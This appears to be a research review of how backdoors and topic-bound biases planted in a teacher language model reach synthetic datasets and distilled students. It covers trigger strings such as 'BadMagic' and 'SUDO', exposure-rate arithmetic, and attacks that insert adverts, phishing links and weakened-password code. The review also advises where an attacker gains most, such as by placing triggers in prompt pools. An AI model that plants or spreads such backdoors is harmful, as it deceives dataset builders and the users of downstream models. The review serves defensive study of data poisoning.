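# When a backdoored teacher model's hidden behaviour reaches synthetic training data

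## How a hidden rule in a teacher could enter a dataset

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher (some papers say generator). This is called distillation, and part of its appeal is price. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on the result and got an assistant that roughly matched its teacher in a small blind comparison, with 90 wins to 89. Pipelines have since grown. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model fine-tuned on more than 20 million rows of data. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, wrote most of the answers.

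A teacher may carry a backdoor, a planted rule that makes a model behave in a chosen way when a trigger is present and normally otherwise. The trigger can be a word, phrase, topic or other condition in the input, and the payload is the behaviour or text that the attacker wants. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) lists ways such a model can arise: an attacker uploads it to an open repository, an attacker plants web documents that someone else's model later trains on, or a well-meaning developer includes poisoned data by accident. Whoever then uses the model as a teacher does not know the trigger and may never type it, so the content of the dataset depends on the prompts as much as on the teacher.

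### From a prompt to a student

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, used a very simple backdoor. The trigger is the string "tq" and the payload is a fixed one-sentence refusal. Suppose a dataset builder asks a teacher with this rule to name three rivers in France. The teacher names them, and the builder's script stores the instruction and the answer together as one row. A later instruction about bread happens to end in "tq". The teacher refuses, and the script stores the refusal as the answer, so a bad row enters the dataset without anyone inserting it by hand.

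Training then makes the student more likely to produce each stored answer when given its stored instruction. The first row makes the student slightly better at answering questions about rivers. The bread row makes it slightly more likely to refuse, either when "tq" appears or in general. Much of what follows depends on which of these happens.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) formalise the same pipeline in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*. The builder assembles a set of queries, collects one response to each from the teacher, and trains a new model on the pairs. In their version, the attacker has shaped the teacher but does not control the queries. Real pipelines usually filter the responses before adding them to the dataset. For coding prompts that came with test cases, Yang and colleagues kept only the answers whose code was correct. Such a filter would remove a refusal but keep a correct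 program with an advertisement in its comments.

The collection of instructions that a builder sends to the teacher is the prompt pool, and builders fill it from four main sources.

- They take over prompts that already exist. Yang and colleagues used 4.6 million chat rows whose prompts came from LMSYS and WildChat, two collections of people's conversations with chatbots.
- They start from seed tasks, hand-written examples from which a model produces further instructions. Taori and colleagues began with 175. Some builders also have a model rewrite instructions to be harder, longer or different, which gives evolved instructions.
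- They supply a list of topics and let a model write the instructions. *Neurograf v1* (2026), on a family of Romanian language models, describes fine-tuning data that grew mostly out of topics from Romanian web pages.
- They let the teacher invent the instructions with no seed and no topic. One method, which *Icon²* (2025) adopts, gives a chat model only the template text that normally comes before a user's message, and the model goes on to write the message itself.

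Large datasets mix prompts from different sources. Alongside the chat prompts, Yang and colleagues had 120,000 command-line tasks generated from seed prompts, 140,000 generated from a list of skills, and about 700,000 conversations in which one copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI open-weight model, played the user. A trigger could be absent from one part and fairly common in another. When the teacher writes the prompts, the attacker who shaped the teacher also has some influence over them.

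### Backdoors, always-on biases and topic-bound biases

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoor as a conditional policy. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and T for the trigger. The model's distribution over answers is then

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_base(y | x) otherwise.

The model has two output distributions, and the trigger decides which one applies. The base distribution is the normal one, so a builder who reads through ordinary answers finds nothing wrong with them. Trained models only approximate this clean switch. In the same paper, pieces of a trigger often worked as well as the whole: for the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one token of a five-token trigger set off the payload roughly half the time. (A token is the word or word-piece that a language model reads and writes one at a time.)

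An always-on bias can show on any prompt, while a topic-bound bias shows whenever a prompt concerns a certain subject or task. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted both kinds, which they call untargeted and targeted propagation. In one of their examples, a model summarises an angry review of a glass that shattered and closes by recommending a retailer called Gibble Shopping. The summary is otherwise fine, and the prompt contains no odd string that would reveal the bias.

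Strictly speaking, a topic-bound bias also fits the formula above, with the topic as T, and researchers do not consistently distinguish the two. BackdoorLLM, a standard collection of backdoored models, includes one whose trigger is any mention of OpenAI. For someone building a dataset, the useful distinction is how many ordinary prompts meet the condition. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between a bias that is active during data generation, and so is present in the rows, where the builder might find it, and a backdoor, which is meant to stay dormant on clean prompts and so stay out of the rows.

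### What the student gets to see

In text distillation, also called sequence distillation, the student trains on text sampled from the teacher. For a prompt p and a reply made of tokens r₁, r₂, …, the training loss is the sum of −log f(rᵢ | p, earlier tokens), where f is the student's probability for the teacher's token. The text shows which token the teacher chose at each step, but not the probabilities it gave to the other tokens.

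Logit distillation passes on more information than sampled text does, because the student also receives the teacher's probabilities for each next token, or for the likeliest few, and trains to match them. If a hypothetical teacher begins its answer with "The" 98% of the time and with the first word of a refusal 2% of the time, a single sampled answer will almost certainly begin with "The" and look clean, but the probabilities will still include the 2%. When a prompt partly triggers a backdoor, the logits can reflect this even if the text does not. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), which used a trigger built from words that were common in the prompts, students that had seen no triggered examples picked up a refusal backdoor from logits but almost none of it from text.

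In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher's token probabilities correct them, so the teacher contributes no finished rows. The next part counts rows, which describes text distillation best. For the other two methods, the share of prompts with the trigger still matters, but counting visible payloads can miss part of what the student receives.

### Counting payload rows

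Four rates are enough for the count.

The attack success rate, a, is how often a model shows the payload when the trigger is present, and the false trigger rate, f, is how often it does so when the trigger is absent. The exposure rate, q, is the share of prompts sent to the teacher that contain the trigger. These three rates determine the infection rate, which is the share of generated examples that contain the payload.

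Suppose the builder sends N prompts and keeps one answer to each. Then Nq prompts contain the trigger, and a fraction a of them produce the payload. The other N(1 − q) prompts do not contain it, and a fraction f of those produce the payload anyway. The expected number of payload rows is

N[qa + (1 − q)f],

and dividing by N gives the expected infection rate, qa + (1 − q)f.

The rates a and f have to be those for the prompts the builder actually sends, and published figures often come from quite different prompts. De Muri and colleagues measured both on 300 harmful requests because their payload was compliance with such requests. In a pool full of recipes and grammar questions, that payload would have few chances to appear, with or without the trigger.

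This worked example uses N = 52,000, the size of the Alpaca dataset. The other values are illustrative. For the backdoor and the topic-bound bias, a = 0.9 and f = 0.001. For the always-on bias, the payload appears in 30% of answers whatever the prompt, so a and f are both 0.3.

| Case | Exposure rate q | Payload rows with the trigger, Nqa | Payload rows without it, N(1 − q)f | Total | Infection rate |
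|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that never occurs | 0 | 0 | 52 | 52 | 0.1% |
| Topic in 0.2% of prompts | 0.002 | 94 | 52 | 146 | 0.28% |
| Always-on bias | none, as there is no trigger | 0 | 15,600 | 15,600 | 30% |

The 52 rows in the top line are all misfires, so their number depends on f, the rate at which the backdoor fires without its trigger. With f = 0 there would be none. The teachers that Sumit and colleagues built gave the planted refusal to between 0.1% and 2.2% of unmodified instructions, averaged over training runs. At 2.2%, the same dataset would hold 1,144 payload rows even though it contains no triggers.

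The 0.2% in the middle line is a realistic order of magnitude for a specific topic. Liang and colleagues measured how many queries in large public datasets related to their attackers' chosen subjects, such as Donald Trump, and the shares ranged from 0.00% to 0.24%. At 0.2%, only 104 of the 52,000 prompts concern the topic. Since a cannot rise above 1, the first term cannot exceed 104 rows, however heavily the attacker poisons the teacher. Liang and colleagues likewise argue that a very high dose of poison in the teacher's training set does not help an attacker who cannot choose the queries.

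An attacker gains far more by putting triggered text into a prompt pool, a handful of seed tasks or a topic list than by raising a from 0.9 to 0.99. Each extra percentage point of exposure adds N × 0.01 × (a − f) payload rows, or about 467 in this example. The always-on bias needs no access to the prompts, because it produces the same number of payload rows for any mix of prompts, provided the payload is equally likely on all of them.

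These figures are averages, so the counts in a real run would vary. If the answers are independent, the 52 misfires would typically vary by about seven in either direction. Filtering the data afterwards would also change the totals.

### What a payload row teaches

The two terms add up to the number of payload rows, but a student model does not learn the same thing from all of these rows. A payload row is *paired* if its prompt contains the trigger and *stray* if it does not.

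A paired row sits among tens of thousands of rows in which prompts without the trigger get normal answers. The student can fit all of these rows by making the payload depend on the trigger, which is the attacker's rule. A stray row has the payload but no trigger, so to fit it the student has to make the payload slightly more likely in general or tie it to some accidental feature of that prompt. Whether a row is paired or stray depends on the prompt as the builder stores it. If the trigger was in a template that the builder strips out before saving, every paired row becomes a stray one.

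*Conditional misalignment* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis, that a model lowers its loss during fine-tuning partly by changing its overall behaviour and partly by learning tendencies that depend on features of the context. The paper's example of both is GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code, which gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts were changed slightly to resemble a coding task.

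A more direct test comes from work on inoculation prompting, a training method that pairs examples of an unwanted behaviour with a prompt that openly asks for it, so that the behaviour stays attached to that prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on six combinations of model and behaviour. Putting examples of the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts made it spread to prompts that had never asked for it. Replacing up to half of the bad examples under the inoculation prompt with clean answers had little effect on that spread, but it reduced the behaviour under the inoculation prompt itself, roughly in line with the share of bad examples that remained.

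In the terms used here, stray rows spread the payload. Triggered prompts that the teacher answers normally weaken the rule. There are Nq(1 − a) of these, or about ten in the topic example against 94 paired rows, so the rule would weaken only slightly. The comparison with inoculation prompts is imperfect because they describe the behaviour in plain language, while "tq" means nothing, so a student has more to work out from "tq".

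The totals in the table don't show what the rows in each case can teach the student. The trigger that never occurs leaves 52 stray rows, which can at most make the student slightly more likely to produce the payload on any prompt and can teach it nothing about the trigger. The topic leaves 94 rows that can teach the condition and 52 that make it harder to learn. The always-on bias leaves 15,600 stray rows, all of which show the behaviour the attacker wanted, because this bias was meant to have no condition.

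### Whether the student learns the rule

Any experiment in this field therefore raises the questions of whether the payload reached the data and whether the student learned the rule. We can use the formula to answer the first, but we have to test the student to answer the second, since a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the other.

Sumit and colleagues distilled backdoored teachers of 3 to 4 billion parameters into students of 0.5 to 1 billion, using 3,000 prompts. In the main condition, 150 of these contained the trigger "tq". The students trained on both the teacher's text and its token probabilities. To test whether a student had learned this particular trigger, they compared how often it refused on "tq" with how often it refused on six other two-letter strings, such as "zx", and called the difference selectivity. When the data contained no triggered prompts, selectivity stayed within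 0.004 of zero in all three model families.

With 60 triggered prompts in the dataset, each ending in "tq", the smallest student (from the Qwen family) had a selectivity of only 0.008. With 150, it reached 0.513. The teacher refused on "tq" more than 99% of the time, so the 60 prompts had already put refusals into the dataset, but the student did not learn the rule from them. The number of paired rows and their share of the dataset rose together, so it is impossible to say which one matters here.

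The trigger's position also mattered. In another set of runs, "tq" appeared at a random point in the instruction. The Qwen teacher refused 96% of these inputs, so most of the 150 triggered rows must have contained the payload. Its student refused 16% of inputs with "tq", 19% of those with the other strings, and 12% of untouched instructions, compared with about 2% of untouched instructions for the teacher. The student had become more likely to refuse in general, but had not learned to refuse specifically in response to "tq".

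A student that seems fully infected may have learned a different rule from its teacher's, or a much looser one than the attacker planted. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measure learning by the Conditional Gap, which is the attack success rate minus the false trigger rate. The Qwen student trained on 150 prompts that ended in "tq" refused on 95% of instructions with the trigger and 4.5% of unmodified ones, a gap of about 0.9. It also refused on 44% of instructions that ended in one of the wrong strings, so its rule was closer to "refuse when the prompt ends in odd letters, especially these two". The false trigger rate won't reveal this if every trigger-free test prompt is an ordinary one.

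*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports similar looseness when the condition is a sentence in plain English. Models trained on insecure code under a system prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil behaved well under ordinary system prompts. The bad behaviour returned under "You are evil", as expected, but also to some degree under "You write secure code".

Answering no to the first question doesn't quite settle the matter either. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. Counting the payload rows in such data would give an infection rate of zero.

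## Ordinary backdoors and ordinary prompts

Two studies have tested standard backdoors under prompts that the attacker did not choose. Liang and colleagues counted how often payloads appeared in data from backdoored teachers. De Muri and colleagues distilled backdoored teachers into students and then tried the triggers on the students. Almost none of the backdoor behaviour carried over in either study, though some of the tests were easier to pass than they look.

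### Five standard triggers

Most of the attacks in both studies come from one benchmark, *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which includes five attacks that plant a backdoor through training data. In each, the attacker fine-tunes a model on a mixture of normal examples and poisoned ones, where the prompt contains a trigger and the answer shows the payload. The attacks differ in the trigger they use.

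- BadNets inserts the invented word "BadMagic" at a random point in the prompt.
- VPI puts "Discussing OpenAI" at the start.
- Sleeper puts "Current year: 2024" at the start.
- MTBA picks one of these three at random for each poisoned prompt, so that any of them can set off the payload.
- CTBA puts all three into the same prompt, in different places.

Researchers still use this set. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that several parties fine-tune together, tests the same five.

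Virtual prompt injection (VPI) was originally an attack triggered by a topic. For instance, the model would turn negative whenever the conversation concerned OpenAI. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore classes VPI as semantically triggered, or set off by the prompt's meaning. In the benchmark, however, every poisoned VPI prompt opens with the same two words, and a model can learn those words without learning anything about the topic. De Muri and colleagues describe the trigger as any mention of OpenAI but list it as that fixed two-word phrase. So neither study's VPI results show how a real topic trigger would perform.

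### How much payload reached the data

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a few thousand examples, of which 2% (80 to 100) were poisoned. Each poisoned model then answered queries from a different part of the same dataset, which was Alpaca for the backdoors. The payloads were compliance with harmful requests (jailbreaking), negative replies and refusals. The table gives the teacher's attack success rate and the infection rate of the data it generated, both in per cent.

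| Attack | Jailbreak: success | Jailbreak: infection | Negative reply: success | Negative reply: infection | Refusal: success | Refusal: infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.86 | 0.05 | 99.50 | 0.15 | 100.00 | 0.02 |
| CTBA | 89.90 | 0.12 | 100.00 | 0.45 | 99.50 | 0.40 |
| MTBA | 85.86 | 0.05 | 95.50 | 0.30 | 96.50 | 0.25 |
| Sleeper | 84.85 | 0.00 | 24.50 | 0.00 | 54.00 | 0.00 |
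| VPI | 85.86 | 0.00 | 98.00 | 0.02 | 98.50 | 0.00 |

Most of these teachers produced their payload nearly every time the trigger appeared, but their data was still almost clean because people do not write "BadMagic" in ordinary instructions. With an exposure rate of about zero, the few payload rows come mostly from backdoors firing without their trigger, and the infection columns in effect measure how often that happens.

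Liang and colleagues write that the infection rate is below 0.1%, but six of the fifteen figures in their table are higher, and the largest is above 0.4%. All fifteen are still well below the 2% of poison in the teacher's training data.

The two attacks that use several triggers, CTBA and MTBA, had the highest infection rates. This may be because part of a trigger sometimes works alone, and a part such as "2024" can occur in a normal prompt. But Sleeper, whose trigger contains the same year, produced no payloads. The study also gives no backdoor-free baseline for these three payloads, so any model might have given some of the same refusals.

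In the same study, the researchers planted three payloads that were tied to a subject and had no trigger: that Donald Trump is a bad man, that the mathematical constant e is 3.14, and that OpenAI is the best technology company. When the poison was free-standing text, the infection rates were 0.00% for Trump, 1.10% for e and 0.02% for OpenAI. When it was questions with answers, they were 0.20%, 0.22% and 0.06%. An unpoisoned model scored zero on all three. The OpenAI figures are weak evidence about prompts because the teacher hardly picked up the bias. In direct tests, the teacher showed it 0% of the time when poisoned with free-standing text and 5.26% when poisoned with questions and answers.

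These percentages represent very few answers. Liang and colleagues do not state how many answers they generated, but the backdoor rates differ by multiples of about 0.025 percentage points and the topic rates by multiples of 0.02, which would fit sets of 4,000 and 5,000 answers. If so, the 0.45% was 18 answers, the 1.10% was 55, and each 0.02% was one.

Even if 4,000 independent answers contain no payload, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.075% (the usual 95% upper bound, three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a dataset the size of Alpaca could have up to 39 rows containing the payload, and one with 20 million rows, like the NVIDIA dataset described earlier, could have up to 15,000.

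It is unclear whether 15,000 stray rows among 20 million (0.075%) would have any effect. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about a different poisoning attack, reports that the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned rows rather than their number, although earlier work had suggested that the number mattered. In the post's experiments, 2,000 poisoned rows mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Both mixtures were 40% poisoned, so they don't show what happens at a share as small as 0.075%.

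### What a count of payload strings can miss

Under Liang and colleagues' formal definition, an answer is infected if it contains the payload text as a substring. A strict search for that text would find "Donald Trump is a bad man" but miss an answer that describes Trump a little more coldly than it otherwise would have. It is hard to see what the string would be for jailbreaking, where the payload is obedience to a harmful request and has no fixed wording.

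A string count can also be too high. In one answer, a teacher that Liang and colleagues had poisoned by another method repeats that e is 3.14, then adds that this is really the value of π. That row contains the payload, but a student might learn the correction from it.

Li and colleagues measured the same five attacks without their triggers, and their results suggest how much the payload and the method can matter. Their backdoored versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct refused between 0.00% and 0.51% of prompts that had no trigger, close to what Liang and colleagues found. For sentiment steering, where the payload is a slanted answer, the rates were between 2.0% and 6.1%, compared with zero for the original model. A teacher that gave slanted answers this often would put between 1,050 and 3,150 of them into a dataset of 52,000 rows.

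The two sets of teachers also had different training. Li and colleagues used only 500 Alpaca instructions for this task, so their models may misfire more often. Either way, the very low rates in the table above are specific to those teachers and that way of counting. Another teacher with the same trigger could misfire much more often.

### Why so few prompts meet the condition

To explain their results, Liang and colleagues searched more than 4.3 million queries from three public datasets for any related to their poison. The datasets were Tulu 3 (general instructions), HH-RLHF (conversations for training a model to be helpful and harmless) and OpenO1 (reasoning problems, many of them mathematical). In the four combinations of topic and dataset they report, related queries made up 0.09%, 0.23%, 0.24% and 0.00% of the total.

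They argue that ordinary poisoning changes a model's behaviour sharply, but only within a narrow region of possible inputs. A builder's queries are spread widely, so few fall in that region, and poisoning the teacher more heavily does not change what people ask. They conclude that even a 40% poisoning rate would never increase the risk to the synthetic data.

"Never" is too strong, because the argument covers only prompts that meet the condition. Heavier poisoning could make a teacher misfire more often on prompts that don't meet it, which would raise the infection rate even if the queries stayed the same.

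The share of related queries does not easily explain the highest infection rate among the ordinary attacks. The false value of e appeared in 1.10% of answers to problems from OpenO1, which, by elimination, seems to be the dataset where related queries made up 0.00%. A solution can use e even when the question doesn't mention it, so counting related queries underestimates how often the payload could appear. The form of the poison may also have mattered. A free-standing sentence about e has no question to show the model when to use it, and the rate was five times lower when the same claim was presented as an answer. But the question-and-answer form had the higher rate for Trump and OpenAI, so this pattern isn't general.

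Summarizing the work in plain language in *VIA*, Liang (2026) writes that synthetic data dilutes the poison. This describes a topic payload fairly well, since it appears in a few answers and is lost among the rest. It fits "BadMagic" less well, because the teacher never receives the trigger and the data therefore contains hardly any poison to dilute. The difference matters to a builder because an untriggered backdoor is still in the teacher and will respond as soon as someone adds prompts containing the trigger to the pool.

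The low shares also depend on the pool being general. De Muri and colleagues counted certain words in several instruction sets for a different purpose. "Javascript" occurred 46 times in Alpaca, which has 52,000 instructions, and 1,546 times in CodeAlpaca, which has 20,000. If each occurrence is in a separate instruction, the word appears in 0.09% of the general pool and 7.7% of the coding pool. "Triangle" occurred 178 times in Alpaca and 1,413 times in a sample of 25,000 maths problems.

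Suppose an attacker had planted a topic-bound bias that affects 90% of the teacher's answers about JavaScript. A builder who used the Alpaca prompts would collect about 41 affected rows. One who used CodeAlpaca would collect about 1,390, even though that dataset is less than half the size. The teacher is the same in both cases, and the attacker has not altered either set of prompts.

It is easy to think of more extreme cases. A company that generates training data for its own support assistant might name its product in most of the prompts, and a backdoor tied to that product would then behave almost like an always-on bias. Liang and colleagues' figures are good evidence about large public mixtures and fairly weak evidence about a dataset with one subject. (Their own way round the scarcity of related queries, the Virus Infection Attack, plants payloads that appear in answers to unrelated ones.)

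### What the students learned

Researchers have to test the students to confirm that they are safe, because a low infection rate only suggests it. Liang and colleagues did this by fine-tuning each new model on data from the previous one and measuring the attack success rate in five generations. For the ordinary attacks, the rate fell sharply after the first generation, the only one trained on the original poison.

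De Muri and colleagues tested students in more detail. They used Llama 2 models with the five standard backdoors and added a sixth, RLHF-p. Its creators had poisoned the human feedback used in training so that the model would comply with harmful requests ending in "SUDO". When triggered, the other five backdoors also made models comply with harmful requests.

Each teacher answered the Alpaca instructions, and a clean Llama 2 Chat 7B student learned from those answers by logit distillation. This method makes a backdoor more likely to transfer than training on text alone would, so a negative result is more informative. The researchers gave every teacher and student 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and averaged the results over three runs. All figures are percentages of requests that got a harmful answer.

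| Attack | Teacher without trigger | Teacher with trigger | Student without trigger | Student with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.7 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| MTBA | 5.0 | 10.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CTBA | 5.3 | 36.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper | 4.7 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| VPI | 3.3 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| RLHF-p | 12.7 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

With the trigger present, the students gave harmful answers to between 0.7% and 5.7% of requests. For BadNets, MTBA and CTBA, the rate was no higher than without the trigger. VPI had the largest gap, at three percentage points, or nine requests in 300. That could be a weak effect of the backdoor, but in a test of this size it could also be chance.

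De Muri and colleagues attribute the failure to rare triggers. They found the trigger tokens in at most 1% of Alpaca's instructions, and conclude that distillation carried no signal about the backdoor. That is up to 520 instructions, which is not negligible, but far fewer would have contained Sleeper's full trigger, because a token such as "2024" is only part of it.

Five of the six teachers also had rather weak backdoors. The MTBA teacher complied with 10.3% of triggered requests and 5.0% of untriggered ones, so a perfect copy would have shown a gap of only about five points. Li and colleagues reported success rates of 82% to 88% for jailbreak backdoors in Llama 2 7B Chat. But their measure seems to have been much looser, since the unpoisoned model already scored 21% on it without a trigger. De Muri and colleagues used different requests, counted an answer as harmful only when a judge model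 scored it above 4 out of 5, and got about 1% for the unpoisoned model.

RLHF-p is the most convincing case because its teacher was so thoroughly compromised. The teacher complied with 93.3% of triggered requests, but its student complied with only 2.0%. Distillation did change the student in other ways, though it started as a clean Llama 2 model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original Llama 2 model scored 0.46, while the teacher and the student both scored 0.38.

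The same teacher also complied with 12.7% of harmful requests without the trigger. De Muri and colleagues say that anyone sampling data from it would already see frequent harmful outputs. This is doubtful for Alpaca, because the student complied with only 1.3% of harmful requests without the trigger, about the same as the unpoisoned model.

A likely explanation is that the 12.7% applies to harmful requests, and Alpaca consists almost entirely of harmless ones. Even without a trigger, the teacher may explain how to steal a password, but it still writes an ordinary answer when someone asks for a banana bread recipe.

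This complicates the rare-trigger explanation, because the Alpaca prompts lacked both the trigger and the harmful requests on which the backdoor would act. Even if "SUDO" had appeared after 500 requests for recipes, the teacher would presumably still have written recipes. But a shortage of harmful requests cannot be the full explanation, because De Muri and colleagues later used Alpaca prompts to pass a jailbreak backdoor to students, with a trigger made of common words.

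Refusal makes a cleaner test because a model can refuse any request. Sumit and colleagues used refusal as the payload in their "tq" experiments, and their students also learned nothing specific to the trigger when no prompt contained it. In that setting, the trigger's absence was enough to keep the students from learning the rule, even though the teacher could have refused any of the prompts.

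## Biases that need no trigger

An attacker who cannot get a trigger into the prompt pool can instead plant a bias that ordinary prompts will set off. Two groups built such attacks, and both got large amounts of payload into the synthetic data. Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned the tasks that the student would later learn, while Liang and colleagues hid a sentence inside answers on unrelated topics.

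### Adverts from a few dozen poisoned rows

Chaudhari and colleagues imagine a company that buys instruction data from vendors, and an attacker who pays some of the vendors' contract workers. These workers can add rows to the teacher's fine-tuning set once. They don't control the teacher's training or the student's distillation, and they don't know which models the company uses.

The tasks came from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of 1,616 language tasks. The teacher, Google's Gemma2-9B, trained on 500 examples from each of 20 tasks, or 10,000 in all. It then answered 500 queries from each of ten different tasks, and a smaller model, Gemma2-2B, trained on those 5,000 answers. The usual payload was a plug for an invented company called Gibble, and the researchers counted how many of 500 test answers named it.

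In the broad mode (untargeted propagation), the attacker takes 50 queries from across the student's ten tasks and writes answers that do the task correctly but also advertise. These rows make up 0.5% of the teacher's training data. In the confined mode (targeted propagation), the attacker poisons only 25 rows (0.25%), all from one task, summarising product reviews. The attack doesn't require the builder to reuse any of the attacker's queries.

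The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the payload, first for the teacher and then for the student.

| Teacher, student and payload | Broad mode: distilled tasks | Broad mode: unseen tasks | Confined mode: target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, Gemma2-2B, adverts (mean of three runs) | 69.2 → 73.6 | 5.6 → 33.4 | 69.4 → 76.9 |
| Qwen2-14B, Qwen2-7B, adverts | 63.2 → 74.2 | 1.6 → 38.0 | 93.2 → 95.6 |
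| Qwen2-14B, Gemma2-2B, adverts | 63.2 → 69.4 | 1.6 → 46.8 | 93.2 → 97.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B, adverts | 70.8 → 79.4 | 4.4 → 44.8 | 55.6 → 74.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B, phishing link | 63.6 → 69.0 | 5.6 → 32.0 | 82.8 → 92.2 |

In the confined mode, the payload almost never appeared outside the target task; the highest rate was 0.2% of answers. The Gemma models produced no advertising even on closely related tasks, such as summarising film reviews.

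The broad mode spread much further, especially in the students. One unseen task is to predict what is likely to happen next when trousers have a loose waistband. The teacher's answer is that you put on a belt. The student's answer is the same, followed by a recommendation of Gibble Shopping for finding the perfect one.

On unseen tasks, the students produced the payload roughly 6 to 29 times as often as their teachers. Most of that range comes from differences in the teachers' rates, since the students' rates all fell between 32% and 47%. The student with the ratio of 29 had a teacher that advertised in 1.6% of its answers (8 out of 500).

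Chaudhari and colleagues also tried payloads that are harder to recognise than a brand name, using Gemma2-9B as the teacher and Qwen2-7B as the student. The teacher set 76.0% of its children's poems in the United States without being asked to, and the student set 89.0% there. When summarising recipe reviews, the teacher suggested a meat dish 46.8% of the time and the student 72.4%. The teacher's code imported an unverified library 58.0% of the time and the student's 77.0%.

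The last payload was a line of code meant to make generated passwords easy to guess by limiting the random number generator to about a thousand starting values. It appeared in 75.8% of the teacher's answers and 88.5% of the student's. But in the paper's printed examples, the line assigns a number to the name of Python's seeding function instead of calling it, so the generator would run as usual and the passwords would be no easier to guess.

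### The task as the condition

The confined bias has no trigger word, but it applies only when the prompt asks for a summary of a product review. It is therefore a topic-bound bias, like the ones about Donald Trump and OpenAI that hardly reached the data in Liang and colleagues' tests of ordinary poisoning.

The main difference is the exposure rate. Review summaries made up a tenth of the student's prompts, while the topics that Liang and colleagues counted made up at most 0.24% of their prompts. If the teacher advertised as often on the distillation prompts as it did in testing, 347 of the 500 review summaries contained an advert, which is 6.9% of the whole dataset. If a builder had instead sent the same teacher 5,000 general prompts, of which 0.2% asked for review summaries, the dataset would have about seven adverts.

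The attacker in Chaudhari and colleagues' paper does not choose the builder's queries, but can sample from the task the builder will distil. Sampling lets the attacker pick a topic whose exposure rate is already high, though it doesn't raise the rate of any topic. Finding such a topic would be easy if the builder were known to be training a review summariser, and much harder if it were training a general assistant.

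The broad mode also depends on the builder's prompts. Its teacher advertised in 69.2% of answers on the ten tasks the attacker had sampled, but in only 5.6% on unseen tasks, so its bias is closer to one tied to those ten tasks than to one that is always on. In 5,000 rows, a builder would collect about 3,460 adverts from the sampled tasks, but only about 280 from ten unrelated ones. All the students in the experiments trained on the sampled tasks, so it is unclear what a student would learn from 280 adverts.

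### Why the student can exceed its teacher

The rise from 69.4% to 76.9% in the confined mode is weak evidence of amplification by itself, because the reported spread over three runs was 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student. The consistency across experiments is more convincing, since the student had the higher rate in all five confined comparisons in the table and also for the poems, the recipes and both kinds of code. Some of these nine comparisons share a teacher, so they aren't fully independent, but luck is unlikely to explain all nine results.

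The large increase on unseen tasks probably comes from differences in the models' training data. The teacher was trained on 50 rows with adverts among about 10,000 ordinary rows from 20 other tasks, so it could learn that most answers contain no advert. The student was trained on about 3,460 rows with adverts, and the attacker had targeted all ten of its tasks, so it had no clean tasks from which to learn when to leave adverts out.

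In the confined mode, by comparison, nine of the student's ten tasks were free of adverts, and the bias stayed almost entirely within the tenth. This fits the earlier distinction between rows that can teach a condition and stray rows, which spread the payload.

The student's previous training also mattered. Most students had already learned to follow instructions before distillation. When Chaudhari and colleagues started from a version without that training, the rate on unseen tasks rose from 36.6% to 50.6%. A model already used to giving plain answers may be less likely to add adverts to them.

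None of this fully explains why students also advertised more often than their teachers on tasks they had trained on, since a student that copied its data faithfully would advertise at the teacher's rate.

One possible reason is how the models select each word. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses, where two-thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label everyone a nurse, while one that samples from its probabilities will keep the original proportion. Chaudhari and colleagues' models normally picked the most likely token at each step. A student that could not distinguish the 69% of prompts that had received adverts from the rest might therefore add one to nearly every answer.

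This is probably not the whole explanation. In a separate test, the student was 10.2 points ahead of the teacher when both picked the most likely token, and still 4.6 and 8.0 points ahead under two sampling methods. The meat suggestions are harder to explain this way, because they appeared in fewer than half of the teacher's answers. Exaggerating the majority pattern should have made them rarer in the student, but they became much more common.

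The student may also have learned the attacker's rule better than the teacher did. For the attacker, every answer without an advert is a mistake, and students do not always copy a teacher's mistakes. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that, in a simple regression model, a student trained on a teacher's imperfect labels can outperform the teacher by compensating for its having too little regularisation. Too little regularisation usually means that the teacher has fitted the quirks of its own training data, as a teacher that went through the same 25 poisoned rows ten times might well have done. But the proof is about much simpler models, and the advert experiments don't test the idea.

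Qwen2-7B is not much smaller than Gemma2-9B, but its rate on the target task was 19 points higher. If the main cause were that small students are worse at learning exceptions, the effect should shrink when the two models are similar in size.

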